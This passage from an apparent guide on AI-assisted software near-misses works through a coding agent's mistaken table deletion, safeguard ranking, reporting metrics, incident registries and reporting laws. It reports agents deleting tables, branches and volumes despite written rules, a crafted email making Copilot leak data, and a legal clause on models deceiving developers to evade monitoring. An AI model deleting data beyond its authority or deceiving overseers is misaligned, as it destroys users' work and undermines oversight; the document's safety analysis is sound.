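Suppose the search finds that change 212, released less than a week earlier, deleted a column that only the monthly tax report uses. Nobody had noticed because the report hadn't run since. The team can still restore the data from last week's backup, since it keeps backups for 30 days. The finding also raises the number of dangerous changes from one to two of the 11 database changes.

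### Step 6: Choose a remedy

These five remedies are in order of how well they protect against permanent loss, with the strongest first.

| Remedy | What it would mean for change 401 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the dangerous permission | The system that releases routine changes can't delete tables or columns | Another password or tool gives the same power |
| Delay deletions | The team renames the table and deletes it 35 days later | Nobody needs the table until after the delay |
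| Add an independent check | A required test looks up which services have recently used the table | The test misses a kind of fault that nobody predicted |
| Add human sign-off | A second engineer approves each database change | The engineer skims it or makes the same wrong assumption |
| Urge more care | The agent's instructions say never to delete a table in use | The agent thinks that the table isn't in use |

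The order depends on who has to recognise the mistake, and when. If the release system lacks permission, nobody has to recognise it. With a delay, someone has to notice within 35 days, and a broken refund service makes that likely. A test has to catch the fault before release, and an approver has to catch it while reading. An instruction to be careful works only if whoever is making the mistake recognises it at the time. Workplace safety specialists use a similar order, the hierarchy of controls, which starts with removing the hazard and puts rules and training near the bottom.

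The evidence for this order in software is uneven, and much of it comes from single cases. A later Google workbook chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, describes a mistake that supports using hard limits. Engineers retried a program that takes old servers out of use. The first attempt had left its list of servers empty, and a bug made the program treat an empty list as "no restriction". Within minutes, it erased the disks of every server of that type worldwide. Google then spent weeks auditing the automation and adding safety checks. A similar incident three years later was much smaller, which Google attributes to those fixes.

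Delays have a narrower benefit. When the team renames the voucher table, the refund service will still fail until someone changes the name back. Changing it back takes seconds and recovers all the table's data, but a good test would also have prevented the outage. The delay ranks higher only because it also protects the data from mistakes that the test can't detect. It needs to cover every way of deleting data, which Railway's original 48-hour delay did not. A 35-day delay also won't protect a table that only the annual accounts use.

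Wu's records provide some evidence that automated checks prevent repeat incidents. Wu added a missing line of code in one place, and two days later the same omission turned up in eight others. When Wu turned a lesson into an automatic scan of all the code, no recurrence followed. But this is one small system over about two months, and Wu judged what counted as a recurrence. Checks are also much less effective against new problems, which is the main reason to rank them below permissions. Of the first 15 incidents, the checks already in place would have fully caught none, while those added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from happening again.

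To keep checks independent, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require that the agent that writes the code not define the tests or review the result. For change 401, the test should use the database's record of which services read each table, because a second agent that searched the same incomplete code would probably reach the same wrong conclusion.

Amazon reportedly required extra sign-off after its March outages, though the company denies it. Extra sign-off is quick to introduce, but it uses up reviewers' attention. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that reviewing a growing volume of AI-written code line by line tires reviewers and leads them to approve changes automatically. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals become "click-through theater". Suppose a check has to catch ten mistaken deletions a year. An approver who misses 20% of them lets through two a year, while a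 test that misses 1% lets through one every ten years.

Instructions have some effect. After Wu added explicit prohibitions to the prompts for one job, along with other protections, the kinds of invented claim they targeted fell by 53–92%. That reduction is useful, but the remaining 8–47% would be far too many if each one could delete a table. In five of Yan's episodes, users had relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that a warning in the prompt does nothing to reduce the blast radius, which depends on what the agent can do. Google is equally sceptical about telling people to be careful, and lists "make humans less error-prone" among its examples of bad follow-up actions.

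For change 401, the team should remove the permission this week and use the delay for the few deletions that engineers still make by hand. The test can come later. Each task needs one owner, a priority and a result that somebody can verify, such as "the release system gets an error when it tries to delete a table" rather than "improve database safety".

### Step 7: Check that it works, then decide what the agent may do

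The team should now try to cause the failure again. It can submit change 401 to a copy of the system, then try to delete an empty dummy table on the live system. Wu calls this sabotage validation. The method exposed 67 automated checks that had passed for months without running any code.

A team can't rely on a settings page alone to confirm that its safeguards work. One user in Yan's study had written 14 rules to block dangerous commands, and the tool listed them all as active, but the agent still twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work on the code). Tests can also stop running without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes about 44 tests that disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag.

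Salomon and colleagues recommend repeating the test on every affected setup, because the absence of further DROP TABLE commands doesn't prove that the danger has gone. They also recommend that a named person accept any risk the team decides to leave in place, for a fixed period and with a date for reviewing the decision.

For this team, reasonable conditions for letting the agent work on the database again are that:

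- the live system refuses a deletion by every route the agent can reach
- an engineer has restored a table from a backup
- the team has finished searching the old changes and repaired change 212

The agent can then resume changes that add tables or columns, while people handle deletions.

A team needs separate evidence before it gives an agent wider permissions. Jarmak recommends increasing an agent's authority one step at a time within each class of action, so a good record on wording changes would not justify more authority over deletions. Kasneci and Kasneci would allow automation of low-risk actions, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification of high-risk ones.

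Waiting for enough clean database changes could take months, so the team should also test the agent on a copy of the system. The team could write 100 requests in which a table looks unused but a separate service needs it, and count how often the agent tries to delete the table. Google similarly tests its agents on recent real incidents, with expert-verified answers, before letting them act alone in defined situations. Its control system can still send an action to a person for approval if conditions look unusually risky. The software team should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the agent's permission, such as one more attempt to delete a table in use.

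## What should an organisation record, count and share?

Every measure of near-misses depends on people, or their tools, recording events that caused no harm. The reviewer who noticed the table deletion in change 401 could have asked the developer to fix the file and told nobody else. The team would then not have investigated, and would not have found the deleted column in change 212 until the tax report failed.

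### How aviation gets people to report

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have good reason not to tell it about their mistakes. It launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and agreed that August to let the reports go to NASA, which cannot penalise pilots. NASA runs the scheme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the scheme protects people who submit reports.

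Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends too low. The pilot describes the event on a form that includes a strip for contact details. NASA can use these details to ask follow-up questions. It then stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. Staff also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and its rules bar it from using them to penalise anyone.

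The FAA may still hear of the mistake from another source, such as radar data. It can then rule that the pilot broke a regulation, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

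The stamped strip provides that proof, so a pilot benefits from reporting quickly. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to report these through the system, and it forwards any such reports to the authorities with the names attached.

According to the FAA, nobody has breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System under NASA's management. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, say the system has received more than two million reports. That suggests aviation workers trust the promise of confidentiality, but it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented. Somebody also has to act on the reports. Pilots had been reporting close calls with helicopters near Washington for years before the 2025 collision.

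The aviation model doesn't always work in other industries. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim credit the aviation system's success partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

A software team can copy the main idea on a small scale. It could send reports to an engineer who has no say over colleagues' pay, and promise not to penalise honest mistakes reported within, say, two days. Hiding names is harder because the project's history shows who proposed each change, so the promise matters more than anonymity.

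### What the tools can log on their own

Software teams have an advantage over airlines, because their tools can record many events without anyone deciding to report them.

| Event | What it suggests | What the log can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A permission limit blocks an agent's command | The agent tried something outside its authority | Whether the command would have done harm |
| A test fails after a reviewer has approved the change | The reviewer and the earlier tests missed a fault | How serious the fault was |
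| Somebody reverts a change or stops a staged release | A fault reached at least some servers | Whether luck kept it from doing harm |

Most of these entries will not be near-misses, so a person has to sort them. An agent that retries a blocked command 20 times produces 20 log lines but only one event.

Automatic logs also miss some of the most alarming cases. For change 401, they would contain only an ordinary review comment, with no sign that the reviewer had opened the file by chance. Even actual failures often escape automatic detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A team therefore needs both the logs and a form that takes a minute to fill in.

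For each near-miss, the team should record the kind of change, the model version, which barriers missed the fault, what stopped it and whether the team had seen the fault before. The team also needs to count all its AI-assisted changes of each kind, including those where nothing went wrong, because it can't calculate a rate without them.

### Four measures

The near-miss rate shows how often near-misses occur for the amount of work done. A team should calculate it separately for each kind of change:

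near-miss rate = 1,000 × near-misses ÷ AI-assisted changes of the same kind

The last-line share shows how often the team came within one step of harm:

last-line share = near-misses stopped by the last barrier or by luck ÷ all near-misses

The repeat share shows whether the team learns from its near-misses. A known fault is one that the team has already recorded, so a high share suggests that its remedies are late or don't work:

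repeat share = near-misses that repeat a known fault ÷ all near-misses

The last measure is how long the danger persists:

time to a working remedy = date when a test showed that the remedy works − date of the near-miss

When an organisation measures how long a failure takes to fix, it should count the time until somebody has tried to cause the failure again and could not, even if the team has already closed the task in its planning software.

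For this last measure, the median of all cases is less likely to mislead than the average of the remedied ones. Suppose a team has remedied three near-misses in 2, 5 and 9 days, while two others are still open after 40 and 60 days. The remedied cases average about five days, but that figure leaves out the two slowest cases. The median of all five is nine days, and it will stay at nine however long the open cases take.

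### A worked example

Suppose a team's use of AI tools triples between March and September.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Near-misses | 4 | 12 |
| Near-misses per 1,000 changes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stopped by the last barrier or by luck | 1 | 6 |
| The same, per 1,000 changes | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Last-line share | 25% | 50% |

Near-misses that reached the last barrier have doubled relative to the amount of work, so the earlier barriers may be weakening. The number of reports alone would suggest that the process had become three times as dangerous, while the flat rate per 1,000 changes suggests that nothing has changed.

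The flat rate could also hide a problem with one kind of change. Suppose the team made 50 database changes each month, and these accounted for two of the four near-misses in March and eight of the 12 in September. The rate for database changes would have risen from 40 to 160 per 1,000, while the rate for all other changes fell from about 1.0 to 0.7.

These counts are too small to prove much. Over the two months, seven near-misses got as far as the last barrier or luck. September had 6,000 of the 8,000 changes, so if the underlying rate never changed, each of the seven had a 75% chance of falling in September. The chance that at least six of them did is

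7 × 0.75⁶ × 0.25 + 0.75⁷ = 44%

An apparent doubling is therefore unsurprising even if nothing has changed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.25 to 92. Although the overall rate looks flat, the true rate could have fallen by 70% or quadrupled. If the pattern continued for eight months at March's level and eight at September's, the 44% would fall to about 4%. Even the 4% is right only if the near-misses are independent, which they aren't if one mistaken technique caused several of them.

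The team shouldn't wait for eight months of data before looking at the six cases. If the last barrier misses 10% of the faults that reach it, one gets past for every nine it stops. At one stopped fault a month, the team can expect a failure every nine months on average. At six a month, it can expect one every six weeks. Tripling the work alone would have cut the interval to three months, and the doubled rate halves that.

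### How the measures mislead

The number of reports depends on both how many near-misses occur and how willing people are to report them. Suppose 20 near-misses happen every month. If staff report one in five, the team sees four. If a new policy persuades staff to report three in five, the team sees 12, although the work is no more dangerous. Kumar and colleagues note that even the aviation system's voluntary reports can't, by its own account, show how often events happen or establish a stable trend.

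Automatic logs offer a partial check on voluntary reports. If voluntary reports triple while blocked commands per 1,000 changes stay level, people have probably become more open about reporting. But logged counts also rise when a new test or a tighter permission limit catches events that previously left no trace, so the team should note the date of every such change next to its figures.

A target for fewer near-misses is worse than no target, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop reporting them. If a manager promises a bonus for staying below five a month, a developer who finds the fifth has a reason to fix it quietly. The reported figure falls, and the team loses the chance to fix the weakness that led to the near-miss.

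Staff can distort the other measures too. They can lower the last-line share by reporting more trivial events. If the team in the example added 12 minor near-misses in September, the share would fall from 50% to 25%, even though there were still six close calls. Staff can also lower the repeat share by labelling every fault as new. It helps if somebody outside the team assigns the labels, and if managers use the figures to choose what to investigate, not to rank people.

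### What public registries offer

The main reason to share incident records is that one team may go years before seeing a fault that another has already seen. Three public collections show what is available and what is missing.

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of harm or near harm from anyone, so change 401 would qualify. In practice, it depends on a few volunteers and on the press. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that the database held 657 incidents in May 2024, and that four named people had submitted about half of them. Reporting was voluntary and brought the reporter no benefit. Newspapers seldom cover a deletion that didn't happen, so near-misses are probably heavily under-represented in the database.

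Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry covers AI agents specifically. They merged 602 candidate reports into 487 records so that several articles about one event count once. The registry distinguishes realised harm, which a real party suffered, from demonstrated capability, where somebody only showed that the harm was possible. The Replit deletion is realised harm, while a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data is demonstrated capability, because nobody has documented a customer losing data that way.

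Harm counts are easy to misread unless researchers' disclosures and demonstrations are separated from attacks and failures in real use. Harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%), but this share mostly reflects how events became public. Disclosures and demonstrations contributed 285 records and only five cases of harm, while attacks and failures in real use contributed 202 records and 179 cases. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 54% of records on fully autonomous agents involved harm, compared with 8% for assistants. But 33 of the 59 records on autonomous agents came from real use, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants, so the gap doesn't show that autonomy causes harm.

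The registry has a larger gap for a team that wants to know which barriers work, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether any safeguard held. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect what they collect and how they classify it.

The third collection, ROGUE-AI, is the catalogue of 199 agent incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Its researchers collected 253 reports and checked each against the most detailed source they could find. Seventy-six needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name, and two contradicted their sources. One of those two had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster had investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

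The researchers also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. Each rebuild contained the hazard identified as the cause in the incident report, such as tests that share a database with the live site, and nearly all had a matching version without the hazard. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18–33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of those without it. This comparison is much stronger evidence about causes than a news story. A supplier can rerun the tests on a new model for $0.54 to $47.

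Specific descriptions also proved useful to the agents themselves. When the researchers added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for one of them. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83–98%. A shared report should therefore describe the hazard precisely. For change 401, it might read:

> A coding agent searched one repository, found no use of a database table and wrote an instruction to delete it. A service in another repository still read the table. Our tests covered only the first repository, and a reviewer noticed the deletion by chance. We have removed the release system's permission to delete tables and confirmed that it now gets an error if it tries.

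This description doesn't identify any customer or employee or reveal a password, but it has enough detail for another team to test for the same fault in an afternoon. If the near-miss exposes a weakness that an attacker could use, the organisation should tell the supplier first and allow time for a fix.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

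### Which rules cover near-misses?

Most official definitions require actual harm. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | What counts | Does it cover near-misses? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI incident | Harm to people, property, rights, infrastructure or the environment | No | Guidance, with no duty to report |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No | In force, but high-risk duties postponed |
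| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Three kinds of actual harm, plus certain deception by a model | Only through the deception clause | In force |

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses the separate term "hazard" for events that could lead to harm, and its public monitor collects both.

Under the EU AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Sidhu and colleagues list two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendments also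 give the EU's AI Office a larger role, and according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will receive some serious-incident reports itself. A coding agent that maintains an online shop is probably not a high-risk system in any case.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, not to the companies that use them. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category doesn't require harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

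California requires frontier AI developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the state's confidential reporting portal, which the public can also use. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from January 2027 the state must produce an anonymised summary every year.

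Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the emphasis on actual harm as one of the changes that lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake. OpenAI itself has called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

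The rules may soon change. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York has adopted California's definition, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier-AI law that includes incident reporting.

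None of these definitions would require anyone to report change 401. SB 53 wouldn't cover the PocketOS deletion either, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion.

### Should near-miss reporting be compulsory?

One argument for a legal duty to report near-misses is that there are few serious accidents to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. A law that covered only harmful incidents would miss most of what could be learned. Voluntary reporting may not make up for this, because a company that admits to a near-miss can look less safe than a competitor that keeps quiet. Requiring every company to report would remove that disadvantage.

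Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, notes that US rules for aviation, nuclear power and high-risk biology already count near-misses or early signs of harm. Ortega proposes that developers of the most capable models set out, before release, why each model poses no threat to national security, and then report any event that weakens one of those claims within 24 hours. The reporting threshold is clearer because the developer has already stated what should never happen. A software team could make a similar claim, such as "no routine release can delete a live table", which change 401 would have disproved.

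The most practical objection is volume. Suppose 10,000 organisations each report 12 near-misses a month. At ten minutes per report, an agency would need 20,000 hours a month to read them, or about 125 full-time analysts. If each organisation reported only its worst near-miss of the year, one analyst could keep up.

A narrower duty needs a precise definition, because companies exploit vague ones. Wei and Heim describe US carmakers that avoided handing over documents by denying that defects were related to safety. They also cite research on state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. That result suggests well-drafted duties can change behaviour, but it concerns breaches, not near-misses.

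Compulsory reporting could also make companies less honest with themselves. Firms that fear lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records, and a company can avoid discovering a near-miss by not investigating. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim add that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine deters people with the necessary knowledge from reporting.

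Aviation deals with this conflict by requiring reports of accidents and keeping a separate system of protected, voluntary reports for most mistakes. A similar division seems sensible for AI-assisted software. The law could require AI developers and large hosting providers to report near-misses that could have caused severe harm and that no dependable barrier would have stopped. These companies see faults that affect many customers, and they are few enough for an agency to read every report. Everyone else could report voluntarily to a body with no power to punish them.

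Without waiting for such a law, an organisation can ask its AI supplier and hosting provider to accept near-miss reports and to warn customers about dangerous faults that other customers find. If Railway had warned its customers that a single request from an agent could delete a volume and its backups, Crane could have checked his tokens before April 2026.
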